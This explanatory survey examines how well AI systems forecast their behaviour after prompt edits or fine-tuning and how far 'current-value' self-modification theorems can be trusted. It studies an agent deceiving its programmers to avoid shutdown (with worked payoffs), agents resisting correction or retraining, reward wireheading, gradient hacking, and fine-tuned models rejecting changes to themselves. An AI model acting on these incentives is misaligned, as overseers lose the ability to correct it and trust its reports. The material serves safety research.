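# How accurately AI systems can predict their own behaviour after being modified

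## What is being predicted, and how predictions are scored

Developers often change an AI system after building it, by rewriting its instructions, training it further or replacing parts of its code. Any of these changes can alter its behaviour in ways nobody intended. Some AI systems now change themselves or judge changes that people propose. Their judgements are of little use unless they can predict, at least roughly, how they will behave afterwards. Researchers have begun to measure that ability.

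Suppose a company plans to train a model on 1,000 conversations in which a user proposes a flawed business plan and the assistant praises it warmly, perhaps adding a mild reservation. The company shows the model 100 of these conversations and asks whether the training should go ahead. These seemingly harmless examples do not settle whether the training would only make the model kinder about business plans or would also make it deceptive on unrelated subjects. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a very similar problem. A forecaster model read 100 training examples and estimated the probability that the training would increase a named kind of misbehaviour. In one version of the experiment, the forecaster was the same model that was due to be trained. The researchers compared the forecasts with what the trained models did.

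*Consent Based RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes beyond asking a model for a forecast and proposes that the model approve training material before learning from it. The post compares ordinary training to rewarding a delivery driver for speed until the driver happens to run over some pedestrians, then rewiring the driver's brain to do so more often. A driver would want to review those actions before agreeing to the rewiring.

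### Models, weights and modifications

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text a small piece at a time. Companies that build products on a model usually put standing instructions, such as "answer briefly", before every conversation. These instructions are called the system prompt. Everything else about the model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. A large model has billions of weights.

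Training sets a model's weights. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes the usual order, in which a base model first learns the patterns of language and basic facts about the world, and the company then refines it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Much of this refining is fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen set of examples. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a scoring system rates it, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a common version in which the scoring system is itself a model, trained on people's rankings of answers.

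A modification here is any change that can alter an AI system's behaviour: an edited prompt, further training, or rewritten code or goals. Prompt edits don't change the weights and are easy to undo. Fine-tuning can change many weights at once, and it can affect behaviour in situations very unlike the training examples. Fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data sometimes leads to broad bad behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A newer kind of modification rewrites weights directly, without training. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes how the language model GPT-6 Astra repaired a failing controller for a simulated car in a single reply by rewriting 3.5% of the controller's weights.

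### Four different tasks

The question "Can a model predict its own behaviour?" can mean at least four things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

The simplest task is predicting present behaviour, without any modification. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models, for example, whether their next number would be odd or even if they had to continue a given number sequence. They then gave the same model the sequence in a separate conversation to see what it produced. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could just continue the sequence instead of predicting what it would do.

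To predict the effect of a prompt edit, the model sees the original prompt and an altered one and states whether its answer would differ. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes this type of question in its benchmark. The same weights make the prediction and produce both answers, so the model could in principle run each prompt through internally and compare the results. Binder and colleagues call this mechanism self-simulation.

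That method isn't available when the task is to forecast behaviour after a change of weights, because the model that will give the answers does not exist yet. To forecast well, the present model would need some understanding of how a thousand training examples will change its weights, and how the changed weights will respond to questions the examples don't cover. General knowledge of how training tends to go might help with this, but running the present weights would help much less.

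In the last kind of prediction, the model answers questions about itself after it has been changed. Binder and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model to behave differently and then checking whether its self-predictions matched its new behaviour or its old behaviour. These self-descriptions can be out of date. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour and found that the resulting self-descriptions partly described the model as it was before the fine-tuning.

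### Being right and having inside information

A self-prediction is a model's statement of what it would do, scored against what it then does. The statement only has to be correct. Introspection also requires privileged access, which means the model has information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching themselves walk to the fridge, while others have to infer it from that behaviour.

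A model can report correctly on itself without introspecting. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly reports a fever, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Under Binder and colleagues' definition, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not.

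Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looks inside the model to find what caused its report about itself. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, and that dependence must not run through text the model has already written, since anyone can read that text. Lindsey adds a fourth condition, that the model represent the state internally as a state before putting it into words, and grants that this is hard to demonstrate. If a model learned in training to call itself "a transformer-based language model", the report is accurate but fails the second condition.

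For someone deciding about a modification, a correct forecast is equally useful whatever its source. Several studies deliberately leave the source open, including Zeng and colleagues' study and *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which trains models to predict how prompt edits will affect them. Privileged access matters when choosing whom to ask for a forecast. No outside forecaster can fully replace a model that has inside information about its own future, but if the model has none, another model or a statistical formula may predict as well or better. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

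### What a score is worth

Scoring a prediction requires measuring what the model actually does, and this takes repeated runs because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Zeng and colleagues run the original and the edited prompt several times each and record a change if the most common answer differs. Chen and colleagues ask a model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. They record a rise in misbehaviour only if it is statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless training produces in the same model.

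Plain accuracy can also be misleading when most modifications leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose 5 out of 100 prompt edits change a model's answer. A model that always predicts "no change" is right 95 times, and Zeng and colleagues use this same figure to show that such a score requires no insight into any particular case. A model that catches 4 of the 5 real changes but raises 6 false alarms is right 93 times, so it scores lower than one that never identifies a change.

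The remedy is to compare the model's score with that of a baseline, a simple rule that makes predictions without consulting the model. Zeng and colleagues subtract the baseline's score from the model's and call the difference skill, so always predicting "no change" earns zero. Binder and colleagues use the most common answer as their baseline. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, a self-prediction accuracy of 80% on that question is no better than the baseline. In the main test of Chen and colleagues, misbehaviour rose in only about 22% of cases, so always predicting that it would not rise would have been right about 78% of the time. Baselines can be hard to beat. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had language models forecast the later course of training runs, and across all its sources of runs no forecaster improved on the rule "repeat the last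 value".

Accuracy suits yes-or-no answers. For rates and probabilities the studies rely on three other measures.

Correlation runs from −1 to +1 and shows whether predictions rise and fall together with the measured values. Blandfort and Pawar use it to test whether a model can predict in which situations it behaves worse, and they give a constant prediction a score of zero. Correlation does not show whether predictions are too high or too low overall. A model that predicts misbehaviour rates of 1%, 2% and 3% when the true rates are 10%, 20% and 30% scores +1, even though each prediction is a tenth of the true rate. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report the average error and its direction, and estimate how high a perfect predictor could score given the noise in the measurements, because a low correlation may only mean that there was little to predict.

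AUROC is the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen case where the event happened above a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 60% and 30% to two fine-tuning runs that cause misbehaviour, and 40% and 10% to two that do not. There are four ways to pair a run that causes misbehaviour with one that does not, and the forecaster ranks three of those pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

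The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The four forecasts above score about 0.21. Halving all four leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but worsens the Brier score to about 0.31 because the forecaster now gives low probabilities to events that happened. The usual reference point is a constant forecast of 50%, which always scores 0.25, but this is easy to beat when events are rare. If 22% of cases turn out badly, a forecaster who answers "22%" every time scores about 0.17 without reading any training examples.

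### The current-value test

The forecast is half of what a sound decision about a modification requires. The other half is a judgement of whether the forecast outcome is a good one, and somebody's values have to supply it. The current-value test uses the values the system has now: accept a modification only if its predicted consequences are at least as good by the values held before it. Theorists write those values as a utility function *u*, a numerical ranking of outcomes. With E for the expected value, the test reads

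E[*u* | modification] ≥ E[*u* | no modification]

where *u* is the present utility function on both sides, even if the modification would replace it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets a slightly stricter bar and requires a definite gain, on the ground that a change which improves nothing is not worth the trouble.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents that can rewrite either their utility function or their policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions given everything it has seen and done. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and evaluates the future with its current utility function. One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one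 that always returns the top score. The swap rates highly under the new function but poorly under the old one, because the successor, the agent that exists after the modification, would have no reason to win at chess.

The test can call for three of the four tasks. For a prompt edit, the agent must predict the edit's effect. For fine-tuning, it must predict its behaviour after its weights change, which is the task its present weights help with least. In either case, it must also predict its present behaviour, because the right-hand side of the inequality is what happens if it declines the modification. The fourth task, describing itself after the change, comes too late to inform the decision, though it may help someone decide whether to reverse the change.

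Sometimes a model can try out a modification instead of predicting its effects. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), models rewrote their own system prompts and tested each draft in conversation before adopting it. Later, the model using the earlier prompt judged answers produced under the new one. Such trials are easy with prompts, but trying out fine-tuning means carrying out the training and so creating the model whose safety is in doubt.

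A model's yes or no to a proposed modification doesn't separate its prediction from its preferences. It may refuse because it expects a bad result or because it places a high value on staying as it is. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models only on descriptions of their own nature changed their stated preferences about modification, and some of the resulting models rejected changes to themselves more often than before. Researchers therefore ask for the forecast separately and score it against what happens.

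"Trusting" such a judgement can also mean two things. The agent can trust that, by its own values, the changes it accepts will not leave things worse. The people who rely on the agent need more than that, because the test preserves bad values as well as good ones. A model that already tends to flatter could correctly predict how the thousand business conversations would change it and approve them for that reason. *Consent Based RL* assumes that the first model, which does the approving, is already roughly aligned with what its developers want. One reader replied that a "gradient hacker", a model that steers its training to protect its own goals, would want exactly this kind of say over its training.

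## The case that current values are a safe judge of self-modification

According to an old argument, an agent that applies the current-value test will at least not drift away from its starting values. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system will protect its utility function from modification unless its designers explicitly counteract that tendency.

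### The argument for preserving goals

A system with a goal chooses its actions, including rewrites of its own software, by how well they serve that goal. The effects of a rewrite last, so a faster algorithm keeps helping the system, while a small shift in its goals keeps making it act in ways that are bad by its current goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk, gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. The changed agent would work against what it used to want, so beforehand it has strong reason to refuse the suggestion.

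There are exceptions, in which a system would have reason to change its own utility function. The function might refer to itself, for example by giving the highest score when the function stored in the system returns zero. A system short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. Omohundro was more interested in a case from game theory, in which a system may deter attackers by making itself want revenge, even when taking it leaves the system worse off, and letting them see this. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a more cooperative version, in which an agent makes itself always want to honour contracts so that others will deal with it.

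An agent that judges modifications by its current values may still choose to change those values. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a villain who will destroy everything the agent values unless its utility function changes. The villain can read that function with a scanner, so the agent can't keep its old goals and pretend to have new ones. An agent that gives in has still applied the current-value test, because the change scores better by the goals it already has. If it forecasts correctly, it will give up its values only when doing so serves them at least as well as keeping them.

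### Hibbard's proof

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard turned the argument into a theorem. In Hibbard's version, a policy takes the history *h* of actions and observations and returns a pair: an action *a′* and the policy *π′* that will choose the next action. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

The first term is the utility of the present situation. The second is the value of what follows, averaged over possible observations and multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1, so later utility counts for less. The same *u* appears at every step, no matter how often the policy changes. Hibbard's agent, π\*, always chooses the pair with the highest value.

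Hibbard proved that π\* never replaces itself. The agent changes policy only for a strict gain, so another policy π′ could replace π\* only if it did better after at least one possible observation. But after that observation π\* can choose any action and any next policy, including whatever π′ would choose, and it takes the best, so π′ can't do better. The proof also assumes a constant discount and an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, so it doesn't cover the case of the villain with the scanner.

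The theorem applies to the agent's utility function and discount, but not to the model it uses to predict its environment. Hibbard's reason is that an agent can't use its present model to foresee that a different model would predict better. It has to learn that from what has already happened.

Everitt and colleagues wanted a stronger guarantee than Hibbard's. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, by having the agent break ties in favour of staying as it is. An agent that breaks ties some other way might still modify itself. Hibbard's result also holds for agents that ignore the effects of their modifications, so it can't distinguish safe agents from unsafe ones.

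### Actions that choose a successor

At each time step in the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent takes an action with two parts. The first part affects the world, as a chess move does, and the second sets the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent then receives a percept, meaning whatever it observes, and its successor chooses the next action. An agent that keeps its present policy leaves itself unchanged. An agent that changes its utility function changes its policy indirectly, since its successor will pursue the new goal. The model lets the agent make any modification at any step, which exaggerates what a real agent could do. If an agent declines harmful modifications even under these conditions, it will be no less safe when fewer of them are available.

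Everitt and colleagues judge every agent by the utility it really achieves according to the function it started with. Their agents differ in how they calculate the value of an action. Suppose an agent with policy π and utility function *u* considers an action *a* that would install π′ and *u′*. Let *h* be the history before the action and *h⁺* the history once the agent has acted and observed the result. The three ways of valuing the action are

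hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u′(h⁺) + γ V(h⁺, π)]

ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(h⁺) + γ V(h⁺, π)]

realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(h⁺) + γ V(h⁺, π′)]

V is the value of everything after *h⁺*, calculated by the same rule. A hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have at that step, so it favours outcomes that satisfy its future self, whatever the standard. An ignorant agent scores the whole future with its current utility function, but predicts that future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but expects the new policy to choose its actions.

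The chess agent from the previous section can type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Suppose each step is one game, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A utility of 1 in every game then adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With its original utility function, the agent wins 60% of its games, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. After the change, it rates all moves equally and wins 10%.

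| Value function | Utility function used for the future | Policy expected to choose future moves | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent expects full marks in every game after the swap, so it types the command. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as well as before, so it sees no difference. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the game in progress, which the old policy is still playing, and 0.1 from each later game. After discounting, the later games add 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, for a total of 1.5, so the agent keeps its goal.

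### Why the theorems hold

By Theorem 14, always installing a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent. No utility function in the model can return more than 1 at any step, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), and this one reaches that limit. Predicting the successor's behaviour correctly doesn't change this, as Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the agent forecasts with its future policy instead of its present one. In the worst case, the agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score and could be hard to stop.

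Theorem 15 states that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that act identically on the world and differ only in one self-modification. The agent forecasts the same actions, and therefore the same observations, in both cases, so its utility function scores them equally. The tie in the table exists only in the agent's calculation. If it happens to type the command, it achieves 1.5 by its original utility function instead of the 6 it could have had. It might damage its own circuitry with the same indifference.

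Theorem 16 is the safety result. If the initial policy π₁ is optimal under the realistic value function, then every policy πₜ that the agent later adopts chooses actions just as good, by the original utility function, as those π₁ would have chosen:

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose an optimal agent considers installing a successor that would choose badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept some probability, so the bad choice lowers the successor's expected value. Installing π₁ would have a higher expected value, so the agent rejects the bad successor. Any successor it installs is therefore optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. Ties no longer matter, because a modification that ties for the highest expected value is harmless by the original utility function. Everitt and colleagues grant that good performance here is nearly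 tautological, since the realistic value is the expected utility, by the original function, of what the agent and its successors will actually do.

Whether a rational agent has to judge the future by its present goals is a separate dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that it doesn't. They reason that an agent that drops a goal on Monday does nothing to achieve it on Tuesday, but by then it no longer has the goal, so it never neglects a goal it has. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will stop wanting to unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argues that Marian errs when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and is giving up the means to it.

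Southan replied to other readers that the paper doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, only that they wouldn't be irrational if they did. Who is right makes little difference to the safety of self-modification. The hedonistic chess agent wrecks its goal without making any error of calculation, so designers can't rely on intelligence alone to produce an agent that applies the current-value test.

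### What the safety result assumes

Theorem 16 assumes that an agent's action directly specifies its successor, so the agent knows what each modification does. A model asked to approve 1,000 training conversations sees only the training data. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption "an important next step" and suggest giving agents a general ability to learn what modifications do. Their theorem shows what an agent can safely do with an accurate forecast, but not how it would get one.

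The guarantee also applies only to agents that optimise perfectly, meaning their initial policy maximises the realistic value exactly, not just approximately.

Beliefs and utility functions must not depend on modifications. The agent expects the same percepts whatever it has done to itself, so nobody in the model sees the altered agent and reacts to it. This excludes both the villain with the scanner and an operator who notices the chess agent's edit and switches it off. Utility functions also can't reward or punish modifications. Everitt and colleagues consider it an advantage that their agent is safe without such punishments, because a blanket penalty would also discourage useful changes, such as code that runs faster but behaves the same.

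The result holds only for histories that the agent reaches. A successor may play terribly from positions that its own moves would never lead to, because those positions don't affect the value of installing it. If somebody else set up such a position on the board, the theorem would not guarantee that the successor played well from it.

Even if this argument holds, the agent protects only what its utility function measures. The chess agent's function measures the reward it receives, so the agent might leave the function alone but alter the chess program to report a win every time. Omohundro makes the same point about a robot whose goal is to increase a stored count of games won, and advises defining the goal by what should happen in the world. Hibbard works out two small examples of that approach, in which the utility function refers to the agent's learned model of its environment. The agent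 leaves its observations alone because distorting them would make its estimates worse.

### When the agent protects a mistake

An agent that forecasts accurately and judges changes by its current values will resist correction if its initial utility function is wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises a function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U\*. The agent still judges by U, and a switch to U\* scores badly under U, so by default it has an incentive to prevent the switch, if necessary by deceiving its programmers. An agent that can't foresee the effects of a modification has no such incentive. The ignorant chess agent, for example, valued every change to itself equally.

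Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, doesn't manipulate the people correcting it, maintains safety measures and builds only successors that do the same. They find two obvious approaches inadequate. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function. An agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction, but has to learn what satisfies them, would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The second is to penalise deception. The agent would then search for ways to mislead its programmers that the definition of deception doesn't cover, and Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is expected to fail.

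They studied one small case closely, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent gets its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose honest work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can mislead its programmers to cut that chance to 10%, but doing so lowers the value of its work to 9. If shutting down is worth 0, honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and deception 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent deceives. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent does better when the button is pressed. Honesty is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, but if the agent can raise the chance of a press to 90% by behaving alarmingly, again lowering the value of its work to 9, that is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9.

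If the agent gets a reward of 10 for shutting down, the same as it would get by carrying on, both incentives disappear. Stuart Armstrong proposed this approach, called utility indifference. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) points out its main weakness, which is that an indifferent agent has no reason to look after the shutdown button and might take it apart for raw materials.

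Later work gives some reason to think that resistance isn't inevitable. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes a safety layer that counteracts a utility maximiser's incentive to resist changes by authorised people, with proofs in a model of agents that can reason about preserving their utility functions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether an agent will preserve itself just because doing so is useful. Staying in operation may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals as a whole. The same applies to preserving a goal. An agent that wants to win at chess, but wants even more for its operators to have the final say, could apply the current-value test and let them rewrite it.

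An agent that judges modifications by its current values can also keep mistaken beliefs. Exploring, or trying actions that look worse in order to learn more, usually lowers the agent's current estimate of its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may therefore rewrite itself to stop exploring. It could then be stuck with a wrong model of the world, which it would use to predict the effects of later modifications.

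### Why reflection may not repair odd goals

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an intelligent agent would fix its mistaken beliefs but keep its goals, even if those goals seem defective to others. An AI that keeps mispredicting biology experiments has a reason to improve, because almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate predictions. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would, on reflection, keep that goal, because wanting the cheesecakes leads to more of them, which is a good result by its own standard.

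This fits Hibbard's point about prediction models. Past observations can show an agent that a belief was wrong, but they can't show that a goal was wrong unless the agent already cares about something the goal damages. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI's position to that of humans, whom evolution shaped to spread their genes. Most people who learn this don't feel obliged to spend their lives at sperm and egg donor clinics. They go on loving a few children, because they use the values they have to judge whether spreading their genes should be their goal.

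People do change their values, though. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement describes people who came to care about the victims of slavery after years of indifference, and others whose principles changed permanently after they read a story. Humans don't keep a fixed utility function separate from the rest of their thinking, and an AI system might not either. This weakens the prediction that an AI's odd goals will last, but it does little to make the outcome safer, because values that change in messy ways may not change towards the ones the AI's makers wanted.

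### Agents that learn their values

Designers who don't trust themselves to write down the right values could build an agent that learns them from people. Everitt and colleagues note that if the learning works by changing the initial utility function, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. Armstrong uses the term "motivated value selection" for the broader problem of an agent using its current values to steer the process that sets its future ones. The agent might question people when they are tired, ask leading questions, or avoid asking at all.

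In Armstrong's example, an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and is split evenly on which of the two is good. It can ask its programmers first. By its current, divided values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5. If it asks, it will bake a cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half, for an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. The agent correctly predicts how it would act after asking, but it scores those actions by its current values instead of the better-informed values it would have by then.

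The fix is to judge later actions by the values the agent will hold when it takes them. A cake is then worth 1 if the answer is "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 if the answer is "death". Asking scores 2 on average, so the agent asks. But judging by future values is what led the hedonistic chess agent to rewrite its goal, and it also fails here if the agent can guess the answer. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" expects 1 from asking and 1.5 from not asking, so it doesn't ask.

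Armstrong therefore adds a restriction. Write C(u) for the claim that *u* is the correct utility function. For every *u*, every fact *h* and every action *a*,

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

The agent's actions must not change, on average, how likely it thinks each set of values is to be correct. Under this rule, an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already value cakes, so it gains nothing by not asking. The agent may ask a question whose answer it can't predict, but it may not type "return 1", because it knows exactly what its values would become.

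Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that obeys this rule, and suspected that the rule might be too strict to be useful. The alternative on offer extends utility indifference from shutdown to changes of value. When the programmers switch the agent from *u* to *v*, its utility becomes

v − E[v | switch] + E[u | no switch]

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 6 if it keeps maximising *u*, and would expect 2 under *v* if it switched to maximising *v*. After the switch, it receives its actual utility under *v*, minus 2, plus 6. It expects 6 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking the change or inviting it. The modification passes the current-value test because it ties with the status quo.

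The agent wholeheartedly pursues *u* until the switch and *v* afterwards. As a result, before the switch it will sacrifice anything it may value later for the slightest gain in *u*. It may also neglect the mechanism that updates its values, or build helpers that lack that mechanism.

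## The case that small errors make that judgement unsafe

The guarantee of Everitt and colleagues holds only for agents that optimise perfectly, and no real system does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that, for one kind of imperfection, even an almost perfect agent has no similar guarantee. An agent that gives up a tiny amount of value when it chooses a successor may end up, many steps later, with a successor that achieves nothing.

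### Four imperfect agents

Tětek and colleagues use the same model of self-modification, in which an agent can achieve at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. They consider four agents with small faults, where ε (epsilon) is the size of the fault.

An ε-optimiser has the right values and beliefs but sometimes makes a poor choice. What it chooses is worth at most ε less than the best option:

Q(h, chosen action) ≥ Q(h, best action) − ε

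As before, *h* is the history and Q the value of an action.

The other agents optimise perfectly but use slightly wrong inputs. An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that is off by up to ε at each step. An ε-ignorant agent has slightly wrong beliefs, so the probabilities it gives to its next observation are off by up to ε. An impatient agent uses a discount factor smaller than the correct one, so it gives too little weight to the future.

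### How a small loss can grow

Theorem 7 is about the ε-optimiser. Suppose the agent is within ε of optimal at the start, and let πₜ be the policy in charge at step t. Then, on average over the histories the agent might reach,

Q(h, πₜ(h)) ≥ Q(h, π₁(h)) − min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The policy in use at step t may therefore perform worse than the original policy would have from the same position, and the permitted loss grows exponentially with t.

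To prove the bound, let δ be the loss at step t. Discounted to step 1, this loss is γ^(t−1)δ. The agent was within ε of optimal at step 1, so γ^(t−1)δ can't exceed ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1). The bound is capped at 1/(1 − γ) because that is the most an agent can lose. When ε = 0, the permitted loss is zero, which is the safety result of Everitt and colleagues.

If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, a perfect record is worth 10. The bound is then 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and it reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67.

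Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does almost this badly, coming within a factor of γ of the bound. In the chess example, where each step is one game, the agent wins its first 66 games and installs a new successor after each of them. Every successor from game 67 onwards loses. Discounted to the first game, these losses reduce the total value by 0.9^66 × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, so an ε-optimiser may choose this line of successors. At game 67, the remaining games are worth 0 instead of 10.

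The same tolerance also allows rare disasters. Suppose a successor plays perfectly unless its first opponent makes a certain opening move, in which case it loses every later game. The opponent makes that move one time in 1,000, and the later games are worth 9, so expected value falls by 0.001 × 9 = 0.009. A perfect optimiser would reject this successor because it rejects any fall in expected value, but an ε-optimiser may accept it.

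An agent that can't modify itself avoids this growth, provided it stays within ε of optimal in every situation, as Tětek and colleagues assume. The same slightly unreliable decision-maker is choosing at step 67, so the loss is still at most 0.01. In principle, a fixed policy could also contain a plan to start losing at game 67. Self-modification is dangerous here because it can remove whatever was keeping the agent within ε of optimal.

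### Why discounting hides the damage

The agent that starts this decline never makes a mistake larger than 0.01 by its own measure, but the decline still matters to people who rely on the system at step 67. They care about how it performs then, and they don't multiply its failures by 0.9^66. The decline would be no concern if the agent's discounted total at step 1 were all that mattered, but designers may add a discount factor only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation.

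The bound reaches its maximum sooner when the agent discounts the future more heavily. With ε still at 0.01, this happens at step 9 if γ is 0.5, and at step 918 if γ is 0.99. Better optimisation helps surprisingly little. With γ at 0.9, making the agent ten times more accurate delays the worst case from step 67 to step 89.

These are worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate this much. The chess agent's successors start losing at the earliest point its tolerance allows, whereas real errors might be scattered, and some might cancel out. The researchers leave a full analysis of how likely each outcome is to future work, and they assume that no operator intervenes. An operator could stop the decline early by comparing the agent with its original version every 20 games and restoring the original if it did better. Even so, the theorem means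 that a small error at the start doesn't guarantee a small error later.

### Errors that stay the same size

The results for the other three agents are more reassuring, at least about change over time.

| Fault | Largest possible loss | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 | Grows |
| Slightly wrong values | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 | Constant |
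| Slightly wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | Constant |
| Impatience | Depends on both discount factors | About 87 out of 100, if the correct factor is 0.99 | Constant |

An agent with slightly wrong beliefs still optimises perfectly according to those beliefs. It accepts only successors that look as good as itself, and they judge their own successors in the same way. The gap between the agent's beliefs and the truth carries over to each successor, but self-modification doesn't widen it.

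Lemma 8 uses that gap to limit the loss. If the agent's estimate of every policy's value, in every situation, is within ε of the truth, it loses at most 2ε. Suppose its estimates are within 0.1. It might rate both a policy worth 6 and another worth 5.8 at 5.9. The two then look equally good, and if it picks the worse one it loses 0.2. A utility function that is off by 0.01 at every step makes the total wrong by up to 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so the agent can lose up to 0.2, the figure in the table.

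These agents can lose a lot even when the errors in the utility function are random instead of chosen to do the most damage. In one simple environment, the average loss from random errors is a quarter of the maximum.

A constant loss can also be very large. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99, so that winning every game is worth 100, but the agent uses 0.9. It can either win only the next seven games or win every game except those seven. With its own discount factor, the early wins are worth slightly more, 5.2 against 4.8, so it chooses them. With the correct one, they are worth 6.8 against 93.2. The agent loses about 86 without modifying itself.

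When an agent has several faults, the bounds on the loss from each are added together. With the numbers in the table, wrong beliefs at first permit a far larger loss than imperfect choices do, but by step 50 imperfect choices permit more.

### An agent that misjudges its successor

The most important case for fine-tuning is an agent that is wrong about what a modification will turn it into, and none of these agents quite fits that case. Tětek and colleagues still assume that the agent knows exactly which policy it installs, but a language model that approves a training run doesn't know exactly which policy will result.

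In the model, an agent's beliefs are only about what it will observe after it acts. An ε-ignorant chess agent may misjudge how its opponent will reply, but it knows exactly which moves its successor would make. The model also requires that beliefs don't depend on modifications, so a belief can't be mistaken about what a modification does. The result that the loss from wrong beliefs stays constant therefore doesn't cover errors about the successor.

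Theorem 7 fits better, because the definition of an ε-optimiser limits how much value a choice loses, whatever the reason for the loss. Suppose an agent estimates the value of each available modification, including everything that would follow from it, to within 0.01. By the reasoning behind Lemma 8, its choice loses at most 0.02. The agent is therefore an ε-optimiser at the start, with ε = 0.02, so the growing bound applies and reaches its maximum at step 60.

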